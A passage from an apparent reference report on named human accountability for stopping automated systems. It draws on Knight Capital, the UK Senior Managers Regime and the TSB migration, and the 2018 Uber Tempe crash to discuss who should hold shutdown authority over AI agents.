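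Others worried about stopping too readily. According to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), an executive of the brokerage TD Ameritrade warned at an SEC meeting in October 2012 that automatic kill switches could do more harm than manual ones, because they are software and can malfunction too. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA, reports that participants agreed on the idea of a kill switch but not on its design. They wanted time to explain themselves before anyone cut them off. At Knight, where losses averaged $10 million a minute, that delay would have added heavily to the losses.

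A year later, on 20 August 2013, a fault at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. Circuit breakers worked as designed and blocked outgoing messages once they came too fast, but an employee lifted several of the blocks by hand. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. The SEC found that staff responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand the bank's policies on them. The colleagues who said nothing may have taken one another's silence as approval. As with the bypassed protections on Deepwater Horizon, the remedy is to name the person who may lift the blocks.

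Automatic stops can also cause trouble when many firms use them at once. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews with people in the market and concluded that careful practices at individual firms can sometimes make the whole market less stable. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, many firms protected themselves by withdrawing, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse.

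### An agent that acts faster than people can meet

Min and Borch describe automated markets as tightly coupled, meaning that one part's output feeds straight into the next with little slack, so people have too little time to step in. An AI agent that acts in seconds creates the same problem, and no committee, on-call engineer or named executive can solve it by deciding faster. An automatic limit has to make the first stop. A limit on outcomes can do this before anyone understands the fault, which matters more as systems become harder to understand. Some trading firms now use programs that develop their own strategies and are opaque even to their designers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026).

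However, Knight could have measured its trouble in dollars. A company can count an AI agent's spending, its connections to outside servers or the machines it has reached, and stop it when any of these passes a limit. But an agent could do great harm with a single stolen password while every count stays low. Power Peg also repeated one kind of action, whereas an agent can choose among many, including some that nobody thought to count.

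Alert design matters just as much for AI agents, because warnings can arrive well before a fast failure. Knight's warning came 89 minutes before the failure, enough time for one person to read an email and ask what Power Peg was.

A named owner is of little use in the first seconds, but can act on early warnings, set the threshold, stop an agent whose behaviour no threshold covers, and decide when it may run again. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, says that people can't monitor such complex systems and that computers should do it. But at the Senate hearing he had also proposed attaching a supervisor's identifier to every price quote, so that the exchange would know whom to contact in an emergency. The exchange officials who phoned Knight at 9:35 would then have known whom to ask for. UK rules now require each firm to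 name people responsible for its trading algorithms.

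## The UK Senior Managers Regime and the TSB failure

Alongside its rules on trading algorithms, the UK has a broader system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which requires banks to give their regulators the names of the people responsible for each part of the business. The regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

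A senior manager at a bank holds a responsibility all year round and has to answer after an emergency for whether the bank was ready, whereas a fire commander takes charge once an emergency has begun.

### Why Parliament wanted names

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, examined why so few senior bankers had been held accountable. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's 2013 finding that senior people had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

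Claiming ignorance and hiding behind a collective decision are separate excuses, because a banker who blames a committee admits that he knew. Giving each senior person a defined area weakens the claim of ignorance, because it becomes that person's job to find out. It also weakens the committee excuse, because the person still has to explain what they told the committee and what they did about its decision. The commission did not want to shrink the role of boards or stop managers delegating.

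It also thought regulators had been vetting too many people to pay proper attention to the important ones. Under the old system they had approved nearly 14,800 people for senior roles at banks and insurers. By 2020 there were about 7,850 approved senior roles, and one person could hold several.

### How the regime works

The rules list senior management functions, such as chief executive, head of finance, head of operations, and chair of the board or of its risk committee. A firm must satisfy itself that a candidate is honest and competent and then ask the regulators to approve the appointment. In the year to September 2020 firms made 1,360 applications to the PRA and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, because firms can withdraw before it decides.

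Some duties come with the function, such as the head of operations' responsibility for the firm's internal operations and technology. The firm must also divide a list of "prescribed responsibilities", including outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers, among its senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a responsibilities map that shows how they fit together. In the hypothetical AI incident, the three engineers could have used such a map to find out who was responsible for the agent, but not whether that person was available.

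Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their area under control and within the rules. They may delegate work, but they must choose the delegate sensibly and check on the results. The standard concerns conduct, so a manager whose area suffers a disaster has not necessarily broken any rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise advised reviewers to judge the decision and not its outcome.

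The Banking Reform Act of 2013 would have presumed a senior manager guilty of misconduct when the firm broke a rule in their area, unless the manager could show that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this reversal of the burden of proof in 2016. The regulator now has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. The duty to take reasonable steps to stop a breach matters for shutdown because it covers a manager who learns of a fault and lets it continue.

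The original version would have given managers a stronger reason to record everything they did. It would also have made scapegoating easier, because a manager who had acted sensibly but written little down might have been unable to show it.

Two people can share a function, for example in a job share, but the regulators then treat each of them as answerable for all of it, so neither gets the usual advantage of sharing blame. This doesn't settle which of them should act first, and that uncertainty is what makes sharing harmful in the volunteer's dilemma. A firm may also divide a responsibility, so that each manager answers for a different part.

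The board still makes decisions collectively. The chair and the heads of the main committees hold approved functions, but ordinary non-executive directors do not. The PRA regards individual and collective responsibility as complementary, because the board sets the direction and depends on executives to carry it out and to tell it the truth. A board vote therefore gives an executive little protection if that executive supplied the board with poor information.

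A firm can appoint a stand-in without approval for up to 12 weeks in a year if the vacancy is temporary and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. This keeps a function filled when someone falls ill, but it does not ensure that anyone will answer the phone at two in the morning.

### Trading algorithms and kill functions

The rules on algorithmic trading deal more directly with shutdown. They began as EU law in 2018, and the UK kept them when it left. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every trading venue it uses. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm, or any substantial change to one, before it goes live.

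During trading, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk team must monitor it, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Knight Capital's staff could not do that on the morning the firm accumulated unwanted shares.

Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact the people who do. This gives a firm a second way to trigger a shutdown, through people who have no profit to protect. The firm still has to write down who may use the kill function without asking permission, and at what point.

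The FCA has also treated people who approve or monitor trading algorithms as certified staff, the regime's lower tier, which covers employees who are not senior managers but could do serious harm. Their employer, rather than the regulator, must check every year that they are fit for the job. The PRA also expects firms to identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole.

The result is a chain of named people, from the trader who monitors the algorithm to the executive accountable for it. A regulator who sees that a firm's orders are out of control can therefore find out whom to call, though this doesn't establish how quickly the firm would stop the algorithm.

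### TSB changes its computers

The clearest test of the regime in a technology failure came at TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, expecting to save money by moving it to Sabadell's system. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built a UK version of that system and was to run it after the move.

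This account comes from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. Abarca had come from Sabadell, where he had also been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. At TSB he designed and managed the migration, chaired the committee that oversaw it, and was listed as the owner of the risk that it would disrupt the bank's services. He was also responsible for the contract with SABIS.

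TSB planned to switch over in November 2017. By September it was clearly not ready, and Abarca was instrumental in the decision to postpone, so he could bring about a halt when he saw the need for one. But nearly a month before TSB had finished working out a new plan, it told the public that the switch would happen in early 2018.

The new plan soon fell behind too. It put heavy emphasis on testing and included 15 principles meant to keep operational risk low. In January 2018 the bank's risk team advised that an April move would be hard to achieve without overlapping tests that the plan had kept apart, which meant departing from three of the principles. TSB had also run into problems with each of the few services it had already moved, including its mobile app and cash machines. In October 2017 a report that Abarca helped write had found that testing had missed faults and that recovery from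 some incidents was too slow.

TSB moved the rest over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology, and some customers could not pay by card. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until 10 December. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million, of which £18.9 million went to the PRA.

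Once the data had moved, TSB had almost no way to go back to Lloyds's system. In most of the earlier cases, somebody could still have stopped the operation after it went wrong, but TSB's last useful chance to stop came before the failure. TSB was losing that chance by 10 April, when its board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice and so give up TSB's right to a copy of the old platform.

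### What Abarca did wrong

On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter relied partly on confirmations from outside suppliers. SABIS was using 85 suppliers and considered four critical. It had asked those four for confirmation the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April. All but one of the replies mentioned tasks or tests that the supplier had not finished.

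Abarca did not ask for an updated letter once the tests were complete. On 17 April he signed a statement telling the board that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The next day the board considered a 972-page document containing a recommendation to go ahead. The board's papers did not include the SABIS letter, so the directors saw Abarca's one-paragraph judgement of it but not the letter's caveats.

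The PRA faulted him for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the problems with the early services, and for not obtaining enough assurance about whether SABIS and its suppliers were ready. It also faulted him for relying on the letter without checking or challenging it. SABIS's promises were partly statements of what it expected to happen, but he had treated them as evidence of what it had already done.

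The Prudential Regulation Authority did not find that Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. It set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle. The settlement meant that no tribunal tested the findings. The fine came almost exactly five years after the failure.

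In this reference's terms, Abarca failed at escalation. Unfinished tests and earlier breakdowns gave warning, but the people with the authority to stop the migration did not receive that warning in a form they could use. The regime suits this kind of failure because it lets regulators ask one identified person what he knew and what he passed on.

On paper, TSB also had something close to a default-stop rule. The migration could go ahead only after each executive had confirmed in writing that their department was ready. But an unsupported "yes" was enough. A company that stops its AI systems by default should decide beforehand what evidence it will accept for continuing, and should not count a supplier's expectations as evidence.

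### Who else could have stopped it

Abarca was one of many people with a part in the decision.

| Person or group at TSB | Part in the decision to migrate |
|---|---|
| Board | Oversaw the programme and gave a sub-committee the power to approve the final step |
| Executive committee members | Each confirmed that their own department was ready |
| Carlos Abarca | Ran the programme and vouched for SABIS |
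| A second senior manager | Shared responsibility for the bank's outsourcing rules |
| Risk team and internal auditors | Gave the board their own opinions on the risks |
| Outside consultants | Wrote more than 40 reports on the programme |

The board also had some warning in October 2017, when the chief risk officer's monthly report raised the concern that TSB still could not tell how exposed it was through SABIS and its suppliers. The PRA's case against the bank itself was that it had relied too heavily on SABIS because they belonged to the same group, and had supervised it too lightly for a project of that size. The £48.65 million fine reflects these institutional failures.

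A reader can disagree with the PRA's judgement of what was reasonable, but the PRA did not make Abarca a scapegoat for the whole failure. It fined him for particular things he did and failed to do in an area he had agreed to answer for, not for the outage as such. His was the only executive statement with a paragraph vouching for SABIS. The bank had already been fined nearly 600 times as much. However, the notice concerns only Abarca, so the PRA did not assess in it how well the second senior manager or the directors had done their jobs, and anyone who reads only that notice will come away with one name.

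The arrangement may nevertheless have made the failure more likely. The executives and the board relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS, and people have less reason to check something themselves when they know a colleague has formally answered for it. The trick-or-treating children in the Halloween experiment behaved worse when an adult had made one of them responsible for the group. The PRA did not investigate whether something similar happened among TSB's directors, who may have been overwhelmed by 972 pages. In either case, a simple remedy is for whoever signs for a risk to attach the evidence, so that others can disagree with the sign-off.

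### Did the regime change behaviour?

The largest body of evidence comes from the PRA itself, which invited 140 banks and insurers to answer a survey in early 2020. Of these, 120 did. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the units that ran the regime inside firms said it had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry. Fewer senior managers, 83%, had seen an improvement in their own working practices and those of close colleagues, while 14% had seen no change.

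The PRA advised caution about the survey results because firms were answering their own regulator. Even frank answers could not show that firms had become faster at escalating a warning or stopping a faulty system, because the survey asked for opinions about behaviour and did not measure how long anything took. Nobody had asked the same firms the same questions before 2016, and no firms outside the regime took part. Bonus rules also changed in those years, and the memory of the crisis was still fresh, so behaviour might have improved without the regime.

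A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoids some of these problems. It asked bank employees the same question each year, whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to flatter a regulator. But the mix of people answering changed as the survey grew, and all the banks were under the regime throughout, so there was no comparison group.

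The regime's staggered introduction would allow a better test. Banks joined in March 2016, and most of the firms that only the FCA supervises, such as asset managers, joined in December 2019. A researcher with the regulators' incident records could compare how long each group took to contain computer failures before 2016, between the two dates and after 2019. If naming people speeds up the response, banks should have improved relative to the other firms in the middle period and lost some of that advantage afterwards. Insurers would make a poor comparison group because similar rules already covered their senior people for much of that time.

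The PRA found that in 93% of firms, respondents thought people at the right level were making decisions. Most of the others said that staff tended to push decisions too far up, as a manager afraid of personal blame might do. Firms reported improvement most often in handovers between senior staff, at 94%. Careful handovers are a useful habit, since two officers at Grenfell Tower briefed their successors without mentioning evacuation, though a bank can usually take days over a handover.

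Half of the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. A cautious executive might shut down a doubtful system sooner, or might wait for a committee to approve every step. Some firms attributed part of this caution to uncertainty about what documents the regulators expected, which points towards waiting.

The regulators have penalised few people. Between January 2016 and 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it had concluded mainly concerned older rules. In about four and a half years, firms reported 16 instances of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, a number the PRA called modest. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime*, a law firm's commentary on the Abarca case, reports that in April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other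 staff under the regime.

The small number of penalties might mean that managers are behaving well, that firms are not reporting misconduct, or that the regulator, which must prove its case, seldom can. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had any effect beyond that of the earlier bonus rules.

About 70% of supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold people to account, and in their letters to firms they increasingly ask for the name of the senior manager who will fix a given problem. Sam Woods, who headed the PRA, said it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities. This helps supervisors start a conversation with a bank sooner, but nobody has measured whether the bank then fixes its problems faster.

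### Complaints, and the reforms of 2026

Firms complain mainly about the regime's paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses, mostly from firms and their trade associations. Respondents objected to updating statements of responsibilities for minor matters, such as temporary cover or a change in reporting lines. Large firms had to recertify thousands of staff each year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality.

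Several firms also said that foreign candidates, particularly Americans, were reluctant to take senior jobs in a country where they would be personally accountable. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. Both findings can be true, because the problem may affect only a minority of firms. Both groups also had an interest in how they answered, since firms answering the Treasury wanted lighter rules and firms answering the PRA had reason to please it.

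A few firms in the 2020 survey did have trouble recruiting a head of operations, because the job covers so much, and some people found it hard to attract candidates from technology companies, where the regime is less familiar. A bank would look to heads of operations and people with technology backgrounds to answer for its AI systems.

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the regime without weakening accountability. In April 2026 the regulators made the modest changes that needed no new law, such as letting a criminal records check stand for six months instead of three. The Treasury announced larger ones:

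- Parliament would remove the certification tier from the statute book, leaving the regulators to replace it with lighter rules.
- For some senior roles, a firm could appoint its own candidate and notify the regulators, without waiting for approval.
- The regulators, and no longer an Act of Parliament, would decide how firms must write and update statements of responsibilities.
- Firms would lose their legal duty to report every disciplinary breach of the conduct rules, though the regulators could set a narrower one.

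Senior managers would keep the same duties whether or not a regulator had approved them first. Some respondents warned that cutting the number of senior functions too far could leave gaps or overload the people who remained. The second danger is more relevant here, because an executive who answers for ten areas can't watch any of them closely and becomes a convenient person to blame when something goes wrong.

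The Treasury also decided not to extend the regime to stock exchanges for now. Exchanges can cut off a firm whose algorithm is malfunctioning, as one newspaper reported of the New York exchange and Knight, so the people in London who control that decision will stay outside the regime. Opponents of the extension had argued that exchanges give individuals little scope or incentive to take risks, which may be true of trading but is less clearly true of deciding whether to disconnect a large customer.

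On 22 October 2026 the regulators opened consultations on the next stage. The FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that letting firms appoint some managers without prior approval might let in the wrong people. The changes to the law were still before Parliament in early November, when Salem and Borley (2026) wrote about the Financial Services and Markets Bill in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*.

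The people who approve and monitor trading algorithms are in the certified tier, so the reform could end their annual checks unless the regulators make an exception. Separate trading rules would still require a designated person to authorise each algorithm, but firms would face less outside pressure to confirm every year that this person was still competent.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

The regulators have preferred to fit AI into the existing senior manager functions. In 2022 they asked the industry whether banks should have a dedicated senior manager for AI, and most of those who replied thought the current arrangements were enough. The FCA said in 2025 that it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing rules, including this regime. In 2020 the PRA recommended that supervisors use existing responsibilities for new risks wherever possible, to stop the list of responsibilities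 growing.

The head of operations usually answers for the technology, and the head of a business area answers for what that area does with it. With an AI system the two overlap. If a lending department uses an AI agent that the technology department runs, and the agent starts refusing loans to people who qualify, the head of lending may see the complaints while the head of operations has the means to stop it. Each could reasonably expect the other to act. The responsibilities map can prevent this if it specifies which of them may stop the agent, but an entry that reads "technology" or "lending" is too broad to settle that.

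In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to explain, among other things, how much assurance a senior manager needs about an AI system before the regulator would accept that they had taken reasonable steps. Managers can hardly be expected to follow every calculation in a large model. Without guidance, some may refuse to use AI at all out of caution, and others may take too little care and assume that nobody could have done better.

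A bank that buys an AI model from a developer is in roughly the position TSB was in with SABIS. The supplier knows the product far better than the bank does, relies on suppliers of its own, and has an interest in saying that everything is ready. The PRA holds that senior managers can't outsource their responsibilities. Its criticisms of Abarca suggest that a manager in charge of a bought-in model should reassess the supplier after each incident, find out which tests are complete, and pass the supplier's caveats on to the board. The manager should also know before launch whether the bank could still serve its customers with the model switched off, since TSB had no working system to return to.

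### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could adopt much of this without a new law. It could give each executive a short statement of what they answer for and publish a map of these responsibilities. One entry could cover the authority to stop any run, and another the authority to restart one.

If an AI developer voluntarily wrote statements of responsibilities for its executives, they would carry less weight than a bank's. A bank needs its regulators' permission to trade, so it has to take their view of its managers seriously, and the regulators can fine those managers personally. An AI executive who neglected a voluntary statement would answer only to colleagues, who might prefer to let the matter drop. To make executives answerable to someone outside the company, a government would have to decide which companies the regime covered, appoint a regulator with the expertise to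 judge what was reasonable, and give it the power to withhold a licence or impose some other sanction.

Other parts of the regime would need changing. The rule for absences of up to 12 weeks would have to be replaced by a rota that covers the next 15 minutes. Penalties would also have to come sooner. Abarca was fined five years after TSB's failure. In that time, executives at a fast-growing AI company could have moved on two or three times, and the systems they had answered for would be long out of use.

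## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018, and the risk of scapegoating

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The UK regime holds senior executives to account, but in this case the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She was alone in the car and needed nobody's permission to stop it, so the decision was clearly hers.

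### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software and travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

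| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
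| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

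The software detected Herzberg quickly but took another 4.4 seconds to recognize the danger. It then waited a second before alerting the operator, Vasquez, which left her 0.2 seconds. Nobody can react that fast, so she could have prevented the crash only by seeing Herzberg before the alert.

### The protections Uber removed

Uber had programmed the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car covered about 60 feet in that second, and the operator heard no warning. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would merely make the impact less severe.

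The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

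As on Deepwater Horizon, switching off automatic protections left the outcome to the attention of whoever was on duty.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

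She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test equipment, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that her lawyers later gave a different account, in which she was still looking away from the road, reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

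The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's analysis suggests that Vasquez did not need to, because an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. Braking in that time would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

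But staying attentive was hard. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found that people monitor automated systems poorly and notice failures less reliably when they are rare. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

### What the company had done

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber introduced a tablet that made the note-taking simpler, and cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars.

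The two people had different jobs, so the observer did not make it unclear who should act, the way an extra volunteer does in the volunteer's dilemma. The observer could have called out a hazard, and most people would hesitate to watch television beside a colleague. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had themselves become complacent, because they removed the observer when everything seemed to be going well.

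Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

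One manager, Robbie Miller, did escalate his concerns, emailing the head of the division and several other executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash. The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes him as saying that some drivers were not "properly vetted or trained" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Uber's records for the NTSB list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's count may be higher because it included minor damage or damage under manual control. He wrote to several people at once, which drew fewer replies in the email experiments, but five days was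 also very little time to change how a fleet operated.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

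### The criminal case

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the company had done nothing criminal or that a case would be too hard to prove. She returned the file to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her decision on Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture.

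Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which a court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

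In a similar case in 2022, California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. Billeaud describes it as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

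Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the design of the system helps to produce it. The automation does most of the work and hands control to a human when something goes wrong, but the human is still responsible for everything under rules and custom. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours on highly automated Airbuses. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

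Publicity also affects who gets blamed. The public learned of the Therac-25 radiation overdoses nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In Tempe, video of Vasquez glancing down was on television within days, and the police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

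Elish discussed Tempe before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the full findings make it a less clear example of a crumple zone than Air France, because Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing the task she had accepted. The idea better fits how the blame was divided, since the company chose to rely on a task that people do badly and then checked too rarely whether she was doing it.

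### When it is fair to blame the named person

Blaming someone for not stopping a system is fair if they had enough information, time, authority and training, and if they would not have suffered for stopping it by mistake. Vasquez met some of these conditions but not others.

| Condition | Vasquez's position |
|---|---|
| Information | Clear view of Herzberg, but no warning from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact |
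| Time | Two to four seconds if she was watching the road, about one second after she looked up |
| Authority | Could take over at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a knob |
| Training | Three weeks, including practice with dummy pedestrians, but no effective measures against complacency |
| Protection for a mistaken stop | Could log a takeover as harmless, but Uber expected emergency interventions only when a collision was truly imminent |

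These conditions support blaming her for looking away, but not putting all the blame for the death on her. The Grenfell commander, by comparison, had the authority to evacuate but no training in when to use it.

A company creates the same kind of task when it asks an engineer to watch a reliable AI agent for hours and stop it if it misbehaves. Telling the engineer to pay attention will not be enough. The company could insert test incidents into the alerts and measure how often people catch them. If its named person had stopped watching, it would then find out before an accident.

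### How accountability changes decisions

Expecting to be blamed can also make people decide worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

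A person who decides on shutdowns may meet none of these conditions. If they report to a chief executive who obviously wants the product launched on time, they know which decision the executive would prefer. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from advertising agencies had to judge an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to. This is a form of defensive decision-making, in which people choose what will be easiest to justify. Answering to a panel that includes people from outside the product team could reduce the temptation.

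It also matters whether people are judged on how they reached a decision (process accountability) or only on the result (outcome accountability). Much of the earlier research favoured process accountability. One worry, which researchers attribute to a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, is that people who answer for results become more committed to sunk costs, meaning money or effort they cannot recover. An executive who approved an expensive training run and will be judged on its success has a reason to keep it going after the warnings begin. It would be safer to give the power to stop a run to someone who did not launch it.

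Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found evidence on the other side. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Over ten months, participants could forecast the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Those accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did more to help people share useful knowledge. Combining the two gave better accuracy than process accountability alone and better sharing than results accountability alone.

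Forecasters get frequent feedback, so luck has less influence on their overall score. Someone responsible for shutting down an AI system may face only one serious incident in a career, and one good or bad result is weak evidence of their judgement. Outcome accountability therefore suits frequent work such as sorting alerts, while process accountability suits the rare decision to stop. But someone judged only on process may keep following a procedure after it has stopped making sense. Chang and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which pilots who answered for results improvised better when conditions changed.

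A company cannot predict from this research how its own staff will respond. The National Academies advised intelligence agencies to test new forms of accountability in controlled field trials before relying on them.

### Blame, reporting and just culture

Punishment can also discourage people from reporting trouble. Uber encouraged operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but operators could be fired for using a phone while operating the car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually checked the recordings only after somebody had reported a possible violation, and Uber had no other count of how common phone use was. Operators knew that a report might get a colleague fired, and nobody ever reported Vasquez. The NTSB did not investigate whether fear was the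 reason.

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine developed the idea of a just culture to deal with this problem. An organisation with a just culture does not punish honest mistakes, so that people will report them, but it still disciplines recklessness and deliberate violations. A common check is whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, punishing one person will do little, and the organisation should change the conditions of the work.

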